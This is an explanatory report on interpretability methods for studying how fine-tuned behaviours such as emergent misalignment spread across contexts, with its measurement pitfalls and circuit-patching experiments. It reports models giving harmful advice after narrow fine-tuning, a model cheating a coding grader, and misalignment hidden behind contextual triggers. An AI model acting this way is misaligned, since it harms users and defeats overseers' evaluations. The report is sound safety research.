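# Circuit interventions and weight-difference probes for explaining how a fine-tuned behaviour spreads across contexts

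## How fine-tuning in one context changes behaviour in others

Fine-tuning is extra training for an already capable language model, often on a few thousand examples of one kind of task. It can turn a general-purpose model into a coding assistant or give it a company's house style. The examples come from a small range of situations, but training on them alters weights that the model uses in every situation. A behaviour taught in one setting therefore sometimes appears in settings the examples didn't cover. Interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of trained models, have two main ways of finding out why. They can copy internal activity between the fine-tuned model and the *original model*, meaning the model just before this fine-tuning, with any earlier training included, or they can examine the weights that fine-tuning changed and restore some of them to their earlier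 values.

### Insecure code and goblins

The best-known case is *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning a model on harmful examples from one narrow domain leads to broad harmful behaviour. Betley, Warncke and colleagues first saw it in an experiment they released as a preprint in February 2025 and describe in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks in which a user asked for ordinary help and the assistant replied, without comment, with code that contained a security hole. In one example, the user asks for a function that copies a file, and the assistant's code copies the file but also opens its permissions to every user of the machine.

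The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on held-out tasks, as intended, but it also unexpectedly gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues print one answer saying that AI should enslave humans and another suggesting a hitman to a user who is fed up with their husband. The researchers sampled answers to eight open-ended questions, filtered out incoherent ones, and had GPT-4o score the rest for harm. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and the original model never did. The rate was about 50% for GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. Because the researchers selected the eight questions, these figures don't estimate how often such a model would misbehave in ordinary use.

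In control experiments, models fine-tuned on secure code did not become broadly misaligned, so training on code alone does not explain the misalignment. Models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests did not become broadly misaligned either, whereas the insecure-code models typically still refused explicit harmful requests. The most informative control kept the insecure code but changed the request so that the user openly asked for vulnerable code, for example for a lesson. Those models did not become broadly misaligned. Betley and colleagues take this to mean that the assistant's apparent intent in the training data matters, not only the content of its answers. They also found the effect in a model that had only been pretrained before the fine-tuning, so it does not depend on safety training after pretraining. These experiments measured only behaviour, so they do not show what changed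 inside the model.

The other case concerns vocabulary. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The company traced the habit to a feature that let users choose a personality. One option, Nerdy, used a *system prompt* (standing instructions placed before the conversation) with instructions to act as a playful and wise mentor. OpenAI had also trained its models with a reward for that style. In 76.2% of the datasets the company audited, the reward scored outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above outputs to the same problem without them. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its goblin mentions, or nearly 80 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of the traffic.

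That reward applied only under the Nerdy prompt. Yet when OpenAI tracked mentions of goblins during training, they rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it. A habit that starts from a much lower rate can still be rare after such a rise. OpenAI also describes a feedback loop in which outputs from reinforcement learning become fine-tuning data for later training, and a search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with goblins in them. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, although it never launched with the Nerdy personality. If its training examples lacked the Nerdy prompt, which OpenAI's account leaves unclear, then GPT-5.5 learned the habit directly from examples without the prompt. That would not be *spread* in the strict sense, which requires a fine-tuned behaviour to appear in contexts absent from the training data.

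Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, fine-tuned small open models on ordinary user questions with answers that always mention a goblin, and varied only the system prompt. After training under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", Llama-3.1-8B mentioned goblins in 60.1% of answers under that prompt and in an average of 50.5% under others. When the researchers instead trained under the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, the habit was mostly confined to that prompt. The rate there was 61.9 percentage points higher than the average under other prompts, a gap they call narrowness. So a Nerdy-style prompt is not enough by itself to make the habit spread widely. Reinforcement learning, the reuse of outputs or the earlier history of OpenAI's models may have contributed more to the spread in those models.

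### New subjects and new system prompts

The insecure-code model was asked about new subjects, such as marriage instead of file permissions, but the instructions before the query could stay the same. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) gives a similar example. After fine-tuning on wrong advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money with a list that began with robbing a bank. OpenAI links the effect to internal features for disreputable personas. In the goblin case, the system prompt changed, while users kept asking about any subject they chose.

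A fine-tuned behaviour can spread to new system prompts even when those prompts forbid it. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, with no system prompt, to accept harmful requests, which raised its acceptance rate from 0% to 100%. When they added a system prompt telling the model to refuse such requests, the rate fell to 26.2%, whereas the original model accepted none under the same prompt.

A single model can carry a fine-tuned behaviour both to new subjects and to new system prompts, and it is useful to measure the two separately. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 6,000 conversations containing risky financial advice, always with the same arbitrary line as the system prompt, and then asked general questions outside finance. When the line was a random code string, the model gave misaligned answers 60.7% of the time with the line present and 49.3% without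 it. When the line was an odd persona (an alchemist's homunculus), the rates were 67.0% and 27.7%. Harmful advice spread to new subjects at similar rates in both models, but its spread to new system prompts depended heavily on the prompt used in training.

The format of a query complicates this division. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on number sequences that another copy of the model had produced when instructed to be evil, but they left that instruction out of the training data. Misalignment was strongest when they formatted their test questions like the training examples. Insecure-code models likewise gave more misaligned answers when they had to reply with a Python string. A question about world government in a Python template has a new subject but a partly familiar format, so *context* has to cover both the subject of the query and the text around it.

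### The parts of a transformer

Explaining spread from the inside takes a little anatomy. A transformer, the type of network behind these models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of numbers for each one. A stack of layers updates that vector step by step. The running vector at a token's position is the *residual stream*, which Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, describe as the model's running state for that token. Two kinds of parts write to it. If $h_\ell$ is the vector that enters layer $\ell$, then, leaving out some rescaling,

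$$h'_\ell = h_\ell + \sum_i \text{head}_i, \qquad h_{\ell+1} = h'_\ell + \text{MLP}(h'_\ell).$$

*Attention heads* move information between positions. At each position, a head computes a query and compares it with the keys at that position and all earlier ones. It then adds up the corresponding values, giving more weight to positions whose keys match the query well. The *MLP* (multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It consists of many *neurons*, each of which responds to some pattern in the residual stream and adds a fixed vector scaled by its response. These contributions are added together, so a researcher can replace the output of one head or a block of neurons without changing the rest of the layer. Any part that can be replaced this way is a *component*. The LessWrong post *Function vectors as a model diffing tool* counts 784 heads in Qwen2.5-7B and 18,944 neurons in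 each of its 28 layers.

Keys and values at earlier positions stay the same while the model generates its answer token by token, so the model saves them in a *KV cache* instead of recomputing them. In a standard transformer, the prompt affects later tokens of the answer only through these saved keys and values.

A chat model's input includes the user's text and a fixed template that marks where each turn begins and ends. The *prefix* is the part of the template before the user's query, including any system prompt. The *postfix* is the few tokens between the query and the answer that mark the start of the assistant's turn. Changing the system prompt changes the prefix but not the postfix, which is the same in every conversation. The postfix positions can attend to everything before them.

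### The weight difference

The weights of heads and MLPs sit in large matrices. Fine-tuning adjusts their entries in many small steps, each of which makes the training answers a little more probable. Subtracting the original weights from the fine-tuned ones gives the *weight difference*, $\Delta W = W_{\text{fine-tuned}} - W_{\text{original}}$. Full fine-tuning may change every entry. Many experiments on spread use a cheaper method, *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which holds the original matrix fixed and trains two thin matrices whose product is the change:

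$$\Delta W = s\,BA.$$

For a matrix with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, the rank $r$ is small, and $s$ is a fixed scale. With $r = 32$, the value Zhao and colleagues chose, a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix needs 256,000 trained numbers instead of 16 million. Even an adapter with very little capacity can have wide effects. Betley and colleagues cite work in which a single adapter of rank 1 produced emergent misalignment.

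LoRA also makes the original and fine-tuned models easier to compare. Because they share the same frozen weights, a given pattern of activity probably plays much the same role in both, so it makes sense to copy it from one to the other. *Function vectors as a model diffing tool* checked this before copying activity from the original model into one fine-tuned on bad medical advice. On questions unrelated to medicine, the two models had the same most likely token 83% of the time. The author doubts that the method would work with full fine-tuning, but hasn't tested this.

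### Patching, circuits and probes

*Activation patching* copies an internal value from one run of a model into another and checks whether the output changes. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with Paris and "The Colosseum is in" with Rome. The researcher saves the residual stream vector at some layer and position in the Eiffel Tower run, then reruns the Colosseum sentence with that vector substituted at the same layer and position. If the answer changes to Paris, the vector was enough to carry the difference between the two sentences, whereas if it is still Rome, the relevant information lay elsewhere.

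Studies of fine-tuning usually hold the input fixed and vary the model. In *cross-model patching*, researchers run the original and fine-tuned models on the same text and copy activations from one into the other. *Alignment is Localized* (2025) does this one layer at a time between a model and its preference-tuned version. Patching the fine-tuned model's activations into the original tests whether they are enough to produce the behaviour, while patching in the opposite direction tests whether the fine-tuned model depends on the activations being replaced.

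A behaviour seldom depends on one component, so researchers also study *circuits*. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) defines a circuit as a minimal subgraph of components that implements a specific behaviour, and credits Elhage and colleagues with formalising the idea in 2021. In practice, a circuit is a hypothesis about which connected components produce a behaviour, and researchers test it in several ways. *Causal Syntax Circuits in CodeLMs* (2026) transplants the activations of a whole candidate set from one run into another and compares the effect with that of 30 random sets of the same size. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) tests whether a set of components is necessary by replacing its activations with their averages. *Retrieval and competition* (2026) switches off everything in a protein model except the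 proposed circuit and checks whether the circuit alone still produces the behaviour.

The phrase "full-circuit intervention" has no standard definition and could describe any of these. From here on, it means replacing the activations of all components of a claimed circuit at once, normally with those that the other model computes on the same input. A successful replacement does not show that only this circuit can produce the behaviour. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that patching in general can establish that a set of components is sufficient to shift the output, but that other sets might shift it equally well.

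A *probe* measures a model without changing it. It is usually a small classifier trained on activations to detect some property, such as sycophancy. An accurate probe does not prove that the model uses the information it detects. In *Function vectors as a model diffing tool*, probes read personality traits best about six layers away from the layers on which the behaviour depended, though this is an exploratory result from a single seed. The word is also used loosely. The subtitle of *Alignment is Localized*, for example, uses "causal probe" for patching. In this report, a *weight-space probe* is a measurement on the weight difference, used to infer what behaviour training added. A *weight swap*, which runs one model with selected weights from the other, is an intervention.

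### Where a behaviour shows, what carries it and what caused it

Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, fine-tuned models to reply in German whatever the language of the query. Sampling answers shows in which contexts this behaviour appears, but finding what carries it is harder. When the original model generated its answer from the fine-tuned model's cache for the prompt, it largely replied in German as well, so most of what made the answer German was in place before the answer began. In models fine-tuned to extract records in JSON, a structured data format, the cache did not transfer the skill, which relied on the fine-tuned weights while the answer was being written.

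Neither finding identifies the weight changes that caused the behaviour. The keys and values at a prompt token depend on many layers, and training may have altered any of them. The components that carry a behaviour can also differ from those that training changed. The post *Function vectors as a model diffing tool* reports that the LoRA adapter in its bad-medical-advice model modified MLP weights, yet the set of components whose replacement repaired most of the model's answers consisted entirely of attention heads. This can happen because a head with unchanged weights produces a different output when an earlier MLP changes the residual stream. To identify the causes, researchers have to intervene on the parameters themselves, as *Dynamic Weight Grafting* (2025) does for facts learned in fine-tuning. It traces recall of those facts partly to the feed-forward networks (the MLPs) of the final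 layers.

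## Measuring how far a behaviour has spread

Researchers measure spread by training a separate model on the same behaviour in each of several contexts, then testing every model in every context. The results form a grid with a row for each training context and a column for each test context. Cells on the diagonal show how often each model produces the behaviour in its training context, and the other cells show how often it does so elsewhere. Zhao and colleagues filled eight grids, one for each combination of four behaviours and two models. Each grid used 15 system prompts as training contexts, so they fine-tuned 120 models in total.

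The contexts can also be subject areas, such as privacy or safety. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) fine-tuned models on one subject at a time, then tested them on that subject and the others. Misalignment rose mainly on the subject used for training. The clearest exception was Llama-3.2-3B, whose misalignment rate on privacy rose to 13% after training on safety, compared with 31.2% after training on privacy itself.

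### The narrowness score

Narrowness compresses a row of the grid into one number. Let $B(s; t)$ be the rate of the behaviour in test context $s$ for a model trained in context $t$, and let $S$ be the set of other test contexts. Then

$$\Delta(t) = B(t; t) - \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} B(s; t).$$

An invented grid with three contexts shows how the score behaves:

| Trained in | Tested in A | Tested in B | Tested in C | Narrowness |
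|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 80% | 70% | 15 |
| B | 10% | 90% | 20% | 75 |
| C | 1% | 1% | 2% | 1 |

The model trained in A scores 90 − 75 = 15, so its behaviour spread widely. The model trained in B scores 90 − 15 = 75, so its behaviour mostly stayed in the training context. The model trained in C has the lowest score, but only because it never learned the behaviour.

Models that behave very differently can have similar narrowness scores. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B by reinforcement learning on coding problems with a grader that the model could cheat. After ordinary training, the model cheated in 49.8% of answers under the training prompt and in an average of 50.0% under three other prompts, for a narrowness of −0.2. When trained with a standard penalty for drifting from the original model, it cheated under none of the four prompts, for a narrowness of 0. Reports should therefore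 give the rate in the training context alongside the narrowness score.

The average can also hide differences between contexts. Rates of 45% in two other contexts give the same score as 90% in one and zero in the other. The average also covers only the contexts tested. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models in which common interventions hide emergent misalignment behind contextual triggers, so a grid with no column for the trigger would make them appear aligned.

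### Rates, scores, margins and distances

The most direct way to get a number for each cell is to let the model write answers and count those that show the behaviour. For some behaviours, a program can do the counting. Loos and Eberle accept an extracted JSON record only if every field matches the reference, and they recognise German by its function words and word forms. Harmful advice has to be identified by a judge, usually another language model. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) prints a typical pair of judge prompts, one for scoring alignment from 0 (completely misaligned with human values) to 100 (perfectly aligned) and one for scoring coherence, also from 0 to 100. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

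A rate of this kind combines different harms into one number. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on each of thirteen datasets. They scored the resulting 104 models on Betley and colleagues' eight selected questions and on 3,202 items covering eight behaviours, including deception, sycophancy and discrimination. The single rate correlated well (0.84) with the average change across the eight behaviours. But two models with identical rates typically differed by 0.28 on the behaviour where they were furthest apart, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (the worst possible rate). Resampling the test items for a single model gave a gap of 0.07. Equal misalignment rates in two test contexts therefore don't show that the same behaviour reached both.

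Averaging the judge's scores keeps information that a rate based on a cut-off loses. If fine-tuning lowers every answer's score from 100 to 80, the misalignment rate stays at zero while the average falls by 20 points. The average would fall by the same amount if a fifth of the answers dropped to 0 and the rest stayed at 100, though the model's behaviour would be very different. Scores can also be less fine-grained than the scale suggests. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, found that his judge used only about ten distinct alignment scores. Domingues and colleagues partly avoid this by averaging all possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each.

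Both of these methods need written answers. A *logit margin* does not. Before a model picks its next token, it gives every candidate a raw score, or logit. On a multiple-choice question, the margin is the logit of the safe option minus that of the harmful one. Nadaf uses a version for whole answers, with the sign reversed. For each question $q_i$ he fixes one misaligned continuation $a_i^+$ and one aligned continuation $a_i^-$ of matched length, and averages over $n$ questions:

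$$M = \frac{1}{n} \sum_i \left[ \log p(a_i^+ \mid q_i) - \log p(a_i^- \mid q_i) \right].$$

The margin registers changes too small to alter any sampled answer. It is also differentiable, so a researcher can calculate how a training step would change it. Nadaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on insecure code and on the same code with an educational framing. Judged answers did not reproduce the usual result that only insecure code without the educational framing causes broad misalignment. The insecure-code models gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and the educational models did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time. His margin did separate the two datasets slightly at the first training step. The margin may be more sensitive than judged answers, or it may have picked up a difference that never affects the generated text.

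The second possibility is the main worry about margins in general. A margin compares two answers that the researcher chose, and the model might write neither. When one test added a single direction to a safe model's activations, the margin collapsed as if the harmful behaviour had been installed, but most of the written answers were still safe.

Loos and Eberle use a fourth readout, which needs no definition of the behaviour at all. It relies on *KL divergence*, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, which is zero when they are identical. They take an existing answer, run the patched model over it, and record its next-token probabilities at each position. If $D_{\text{orig}}$ and $D_{\text{ft}}$ are the average divergences from the original and fine-tuned models' probabilities at the same positions, closeness is

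$$s = \frac{D_{\text{orig}}}{D_{\text{orig}} + D_{\text{ft}}},$$

which runs from 0 (same as the original model) to 1 (same as the fine-tuned one). Because $s$ is a ratio, a patched model at a distance of 0.2 from both scores 0.5, and so does a wrecked model at a distance of 5 from both. Loos and Eberle acknowledge this, and also that closeness in probabilities doesn't guarantee that the behaviour appears when the model writes freely.

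The choice of readout depends on the intervention. A margin suits a search through hundreds of components because it is sensitive and takes little compute, with at most one pass per answer option for each candidate. KL closeness suits a sweep in which the researcher extends a patch one token at a time and wants a curve. Both are good for finding candidates. But a claim that replacing a circuit or swapping weights removed a behaviour is about what the model writes, so it should be based on written answers. If the behaviour is rare, average scores can add some sensitivity, provided the rate appears next to them.

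### Controls to fix beforehand

A researcher who chooses controls after seeing the results can unintentionally choose ones that make the results look better. The most basic control is to run the original model in every test context. Zhao and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B a system prompt telling it to accept harmful requests, and the original model accepted 76.1% of them. The fine-tuned model accepted 100% under the same prompt, so fine-tuning added only about 24 percentage points.

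Prompts that request the behaviour, like this one, don't belong in the narrowness average, and Zhao and colleagues leave them out. If the invented model trained in B were also tested with such a prompt and showed the behaviour every time, its score would drop from 75 to 47 with no change in the model. These prompts are still worth running separately to confirm that the scoring can detect the behaviour and, after an intervention, to check whether the model can still produce it on request.

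Where the original model already shows the behaviour, a plain difference can be hard to compare across columns. Domingues and colleagues divide the increase by the room left for it:

$$\frac{r_{\text{ft}} - r_{\text{orig}}}{1 - r_{\text{orig}}}.$$

Dividing the rise by the largest rise possible gives 0.5 for a rise from 60% to 80%, and 0.2 for a rise from 0% to 20%. This makes modest rises look large when the starting rate is high, as it was for deception (the original models' rates ranged from 46% to 70%), so researchers should also report the raw difference.

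Some misalignment may come from fine-tuning on any unusual data. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on harmless but odd material. After training on unpopular aesthetic preferences, 5.88% of the model's coherent answers counted as misaligned, and after training on scatological answers, 4.52% did. For twelve of their datasets, Domingues and colleagues used a closer control, which paired the same training prompts with well-behaved answers, and found almost no increase in misalignment. This control isolates the effect of the answers, but it doesn't rule out that any strange answers would have caused some of the misalignment.

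Fine-tuning and patching can both damage a model, and a damaged model may stop showing a behaviour only because its answers no longer make sense. Loos and Eberle therefore scan every answer for repetition loops, such as a short string repeated at least five times in a row up to the end of the text. Under one patching condition, between 17% and 41% of answers had collapsed this way. Coherence filters remove answers from the count, so the results should include the share removed. In Domingues and colleagues' experiments, the share of coherent answers from Qwen3-8B fell by an average of 26.5 percentage points after fine-tuning, so its misalignment rate describes a smaller and perhaps unrepresentative set.

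A model can also lose competence while still writing fluently, so competence needs a test unrelated to the behaviour. Domingues and colleagues test models on science questions, school mathematics and instruction following, and flag any model that loses more than five points while its misalignment rises. Ministral-3-14B had the largest increase in misalignment and lost 6.7 points of capability, so part of its misalignment score may reflect lost competence. Gemma-3-4B lost 5.9 points, but its misalignment rose less than half as much, so capability loss can't be the whole explanation. The same check applies to every patch or weight swap.

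The judge, whether a person or a model, should not know which condition produced an answer. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) reports checking its model judge against humans on 320 answers with the conditions hidden. The judge caught 85% of the answers that humans considered misaligned and cleared 99% of the rest. A separate audit of 80 outputs confirmed all 14 that the judge had flagged but found 20 more that it had missed, so rates from those experiments are probably too low. Such errors matter less when they affect all conditions equally, which is a reason to check the judge on answers from each condition.

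Confidence intervals should treat the prompt as the unit, because answers to the same prompt resemble each other. Fifty answers to each of eight questions are therefore not 400 independent observations. Suppose that one of the eight always draws a misaligned answer and the others never do. The rate is 12.5%, and a formula that treats the answers as independent gives a 95% interval of about 9% to 16%. A *bootstrap* over prompts instead draws eight questions at random with replacement, keeps all the answers to each, recomputes the rate, and repeats this many times. The middle 95% of the results runs from 0% to 37.5%, which better reflects the uncertainty from using only eight questions. Loos and Eberle resample prompts in this way, with 43 to 150 prompts per task and 20 answers to each. For a narrowness score or a comparison of two models, every redraw should use the same prompts throughout.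 Even then, the interval does not measure how much the result would change if someone repeated the fine-tuning with a different random seed. Domingues and colleagues, who trained each model once, note this limitation of their own intervals.

### Why figures from different papers don't line up

Betley and colleagues report a misalignment rate of 20% for GPT-4o, and Zhao and colleagues report 60.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. The training data differ, and almost everything about the measurement may differ too, so these rates don't show that Llama is three times as susceptible.

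The questions alone can account for a gap of that size. Nadaf notes that GPT-4o's rate was only 6% on a set of 48 questions fixed in advance. The rate also depends on the judge and the cut-off rule. When Gupta and colleagues re-scored the same saved answers with different judges, and varied whether a score exactly at the cut-off counts as misaligned, the rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. The cut-off rule can matter this much because, if a judge uses only ten or so values, many answers may score exactly at the cut-off.

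Papers also calculate the rate from different totals. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) drops refusals, code and incoherent answers before calculating it. Domingues and colleagues keep refusals in the total for four of their eight behaviours, such as dangerous content, where refusing is the right response. If a model refuses 40 of 100 requests and gives 10 misaligned answers, its rate is 10% with refusals included and 17% without them.

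Average scores don't require a cut-off, but they depend even more on how a particular judge uses its scale. Some scales run in opposite directions. Loos and Eberle's judge grades how "evil" an answer is, up to 5, so a high score is bad. No formula converts an average into a rate, because sets of answers with the same average can have different rates.

Comparisons within one study are more reliable. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports that raising the cut-off from 20 to 40 on a fixed set of scores increased the average fall in misalignment after further training from 1.6 to 6.7 percentage points, but at every cut-off at least 96% of the 75 runs showed a fall. The cut-off therefore largely determined the size of the effect but hardly changed its direction. For this reason, Nadaf compares each result only with its own control and never compares rates across his own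 sets of experiments. Comparing the sizes of effects from two papers would require putting the same questions to both sets of models and scoring all the answers with one judge.

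## Replacing the activations of a whole set of components

Researchers first look for a candidate circuit, usually by cross-model patching, and keep the components that change the behaviour. Testing components one at a time is a useful start, but it can miss components that compensate for each other, so the final test replaces the activations of the whole set together.

### Building the set

The search begins with prompts that draw out the fine-tuned behaviour, such as medical questions that the fine-tuned model answers badly. On these prompts, the researcher patches the original model's outputs into the fine-tuned model, one attention head or block of MLP neurons at a time. Later layers take the altered residual stream as input, so replacing one component's output in layer 12 can affect every layer after it.

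When the patched model writes an answer, the original model has to process the same text, including the words just added, or its activations won't match. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, run the two models side by side in this way and replace outputs at every token position, whereas Loos and Eberle patch only chosen positions.

The researcher first replaces each component alone and scores its effect, normally as the change in a logit margin. They then build the set greedily, starting with the best component. They add the next best, score the whole set again, and keep the addition only if the score improves. Testing every possible set is infeasible, since there are about 3 × 10³⁶ ways to choose 17 components from 1,008. However, a greedy search can miss components that help only in combination.

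During the search, the model's score on an unrelated task, such as school science questions, must not fall below a set limit. Without this guardrail, the search could pick components whose replacement reduces harmful answers by damaging the model.

The researcher then swaps the finished set in both directions, to test whether the behaviour depends on it and whether it is enough to produce the behaviour. In either case the result is easiest to read as a *share of the gap restored*. If $m$ is a measurement such as the number of safe answers, then for a patch into the fine-tuned model

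$$R = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{fine-tuned}}}{m_{\text{original}} - m_{\text{fine-tuned}}}.$$

The share is 0 if the patch changes nothing and 1 if it closes the whole gap between the two models. For patches into the original model, the two models swap places in the formula. The share becomes unstable when the models hardly differ, because the denominator is then close to zero. Haseeb and Tahir leave out prompts where this happens. Replacing every component would close the whole gap by construction, so a large share is informative only if the set is small and other sets of the same size close much less of it.

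### Two heads that back each other up

Suppose fine-tuning has altered two heads, A and B, and either one alone can make the model give harmful answers. Replacing A removes nothing, because B sustains the behaviour. Replacing B removes nothing either. Replacing both removes everything. A researcher who tested only single heads would conclude that neither matters. The opposite arrangement, in which the harmful answers need both heads at once, gives different results:

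| Intervention | Either head is enough | Both heads are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Replace A in the fine-tuned model | Harmful answers remain | Harmful answers stop |
| Replace A and B in the fine-tuned model | Harmful answers stop | Harmful answers stop |
| Copy A into the original model | Harmful answers appear | No harmful answers |
| Copy A and B into the original model | Harmful answers appear | Harmful answers appear |

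If the behaviour needs only one of the two heads, either is sufficient and neither is necessary. If it needs both, each is necessary but not sufficient on its own. The two rows for the full pair are the same in both columns. A successful full-set replacement therefore shows that the set matters, but the researcher also has to test smaller subsets to learn how its members work together.

Redundancy can also make the search miss heads. If A and B both score zero when replaced alone, neither reaches the greedy stage. Scoring by logit margin helps. Suppose the original model favours the safe option by 2 logits and each altered head lowers that margin by 5, so the fine-tuned model favours the harmful option by 8. Replacing one head leaves the harmful option ahead by 3. The answer is unchanged, but the margin has moved by 5, so the screen still detects the head. This doesn't work if B contributes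 more whenever A contributes less. In that case, copying single heads from the fine-tuned model into the original would find both, though it would miss heads that work only as a pair.

Even a complete set of components may only carry the behaviour to the output, and the weight changes that cause it may be earlier in the network.

### Seventeen heads in a bad-medical-advice model

An exploratory study from 2026 carried out most of this procedure on Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned to give bad medical advice. The author divided the model into 1,008 components: 784 attention heads and 224 blocks of 2,368 MLP neurons each. To save computing time, the author screened only the 200 components that the adapter had changed most, although the size of the change proved a poor predictor of a component's effect. The author replaced each one alone, scored it on multiple-choice medical questions, and kept those whose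 scores were far from the median. The guardrail was ARC-Easy, a benchmark of school science questions. The greedy search stopped at 17 components, all attention heads in layers 12 to 19.

The main test used written answers to 36 medical questions that were left out of the search. A language model judged the answers without being told which condition produced them. The last column gives the share of the gap in safe answers that each method closed.

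| Condition | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe | Share restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 30 | 5 | 1 | |
| Fine-tuned model | 3 | 4 | 29 | |
| 17 heads replaced | 27 | 8 | 1 | 89% |
| Three safe example answers in the prompt | 23 | 4 | 9 | 74% |
| One direction removed | 10 | 8 | 18 | 26% |
| System prompt asking for caution | 10 | 3 | 23 | 26% |
| One crosscoder feature | 1 | 4 | 31 | −7% |

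Replacing the activations of the 17 heads raised the number of safe answers from 3 to 27 and reduced unsafe answers to the original model's level. In one case, the patched model calculated a child's dose by weight instead of giving a flat 500 mg. The best of the other methods was putting three safe example answers in the prompt, which requires no access to the model's internals but produced nine unsafe answers, compared with one for the patch. Asking for caution in the system prompt was much less effective.

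The patch requires the original model, so anyone who could use it to repair a fine-tuned model could just use the original instead. The author replies that fine-tuning normally adds something worth keeping. That may be true, but this model had been trained only to give bad advice, so the experiment could not show whether a useful skill would survive the patch. The patch is useful here as a diagnostic, because it showed that replacing the activations of fewer than 2% of the components was enough to reverse most of the answers.

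The controls for the headline result are incomplete. On the multiple-choice questions, patching the chosen heads raised the safe margin by 8.0 logits, while patching 17 random components raised it by 1.5, so the selection clearly mattered. But the random set was not among the seven conditions in the blind test, so we don't know how many written answers it would have repaired. Patching the chosen heads also raised the margin on the unrelated science questions by 4.3 logits, compared with 0.2 for the random set, while accuracy stayed at 100%. The author concludes that the margins can't distinguish a repair of medical advice from a more general effect.

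The science result may have occurred because training on bad advice had weakened the model's preference for correct answers in every subject, in which case the patch reversed some real spread. Another possible explanation is that the original model's heads push towards correct options regardless of the fine-tuning. Comparing the patched margin with the original model's own science margin would help distinguish these explanations. The blind test can't distinguish them because all 36 questions were medical. It shows which heads carry the trained behaviour within medicine, but not whether the same heads carry misalignment to other subjects.

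The search at first seemed to fail on Llama-3.1-8B, stopping at five components and barely changing the answers. The guardrail was the cause. Its limit depended on each model's science score, which was smaller for Llama, so a setting that suited Qwen rejected almost every candidate. In trials of 13 settings on Llama, a looser limit let the search reach 14 components. On 30 held-out questions, this patch raised the number of safe answers from 3 to 19. The original Llama gave 24, so the patch closed 76% of the gap. Switching the guardrail off had scored just as well in the trials. On the same 30 questions, the patched Qwen gave 25 safe answers and the original Qwen 22. A patch should not make a model safer than its donor, so a difference of three answers is probably noise, as is the difference between 27 and 30 in the main test.

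Each fine-tuned model came from a single training run, and the judge was a language model whose judgments no clinician checked. The author presents the figures as a worked example and trusts the direction of each finding more than its size.

A guardrail can also be too narrow if it tracks only capability. The same author used a similar search to find what makes an ordinary chat model sycophantic, switching components off instead of replacing them. The three candidates with the largest effects were heads in the first layer. Switching each one off did not violate the science guardrail, but it cut the model's agreeableness score from 99% to 51%, 57% and 82%. When the search also tracked other traits, it selected twelve components. Switching those off lowered sycophancy only from 97% to 78% and moved the other measures by three points or less.

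### Five heads and ten random sets

Haseeb and Tahir ran the control that the medical study lacked, on a smaller scale. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B separately on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. For each model, they computed a direction in the residual stream as the average difference between activations on misaligned and aligned answers to 50 prompts. They then copied each of 368 fine-tuned heads into the original model, one at a time, and ranked the heads by how far they moved its activations towards that direction. The top five heads for each model formed its set. Three heads appeared in all three sets.

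In the decisive test, they replaced the activations of each model's five heads with those from the original model and sampled 16 answers to each of nine prompts. As a control, they did the same with ten random sets of heads that had the same number in each layer as the five.

| Fine-tuned on | Misaligned answers, unpatched | Five chosen heads replaced | Random heads replaced (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
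| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

In every model, replacing the chosen set left fewer misaligned answers than replacing any of the ten random sets, and the share of coherent answers didn't fall. The medical result is the weakest, because replacing a random set produces about a third of the drop, and the 95% interval for the chosen set's advantage runs from 1.7 to 20.2 percentage points. The experiment also used only nine prompts. Still, the judge scored general misalignment on the same prompts for all three models, so this experiment is more direct evidence about spread than the 36 medical questions.

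If the original model gives no misaligned answers to these prompts, the five heads account for 41% of the medical model's misalignment and about three quarters of the financial and sports models'. Copying the fine-tuned heads together into the original model closed 22% of the gap along the misalignment direction for the medical model, 48% for the financial one and 52% for the sports one. These last three percentages describe activations, so they don't show that the original model would start giving harmful answers.

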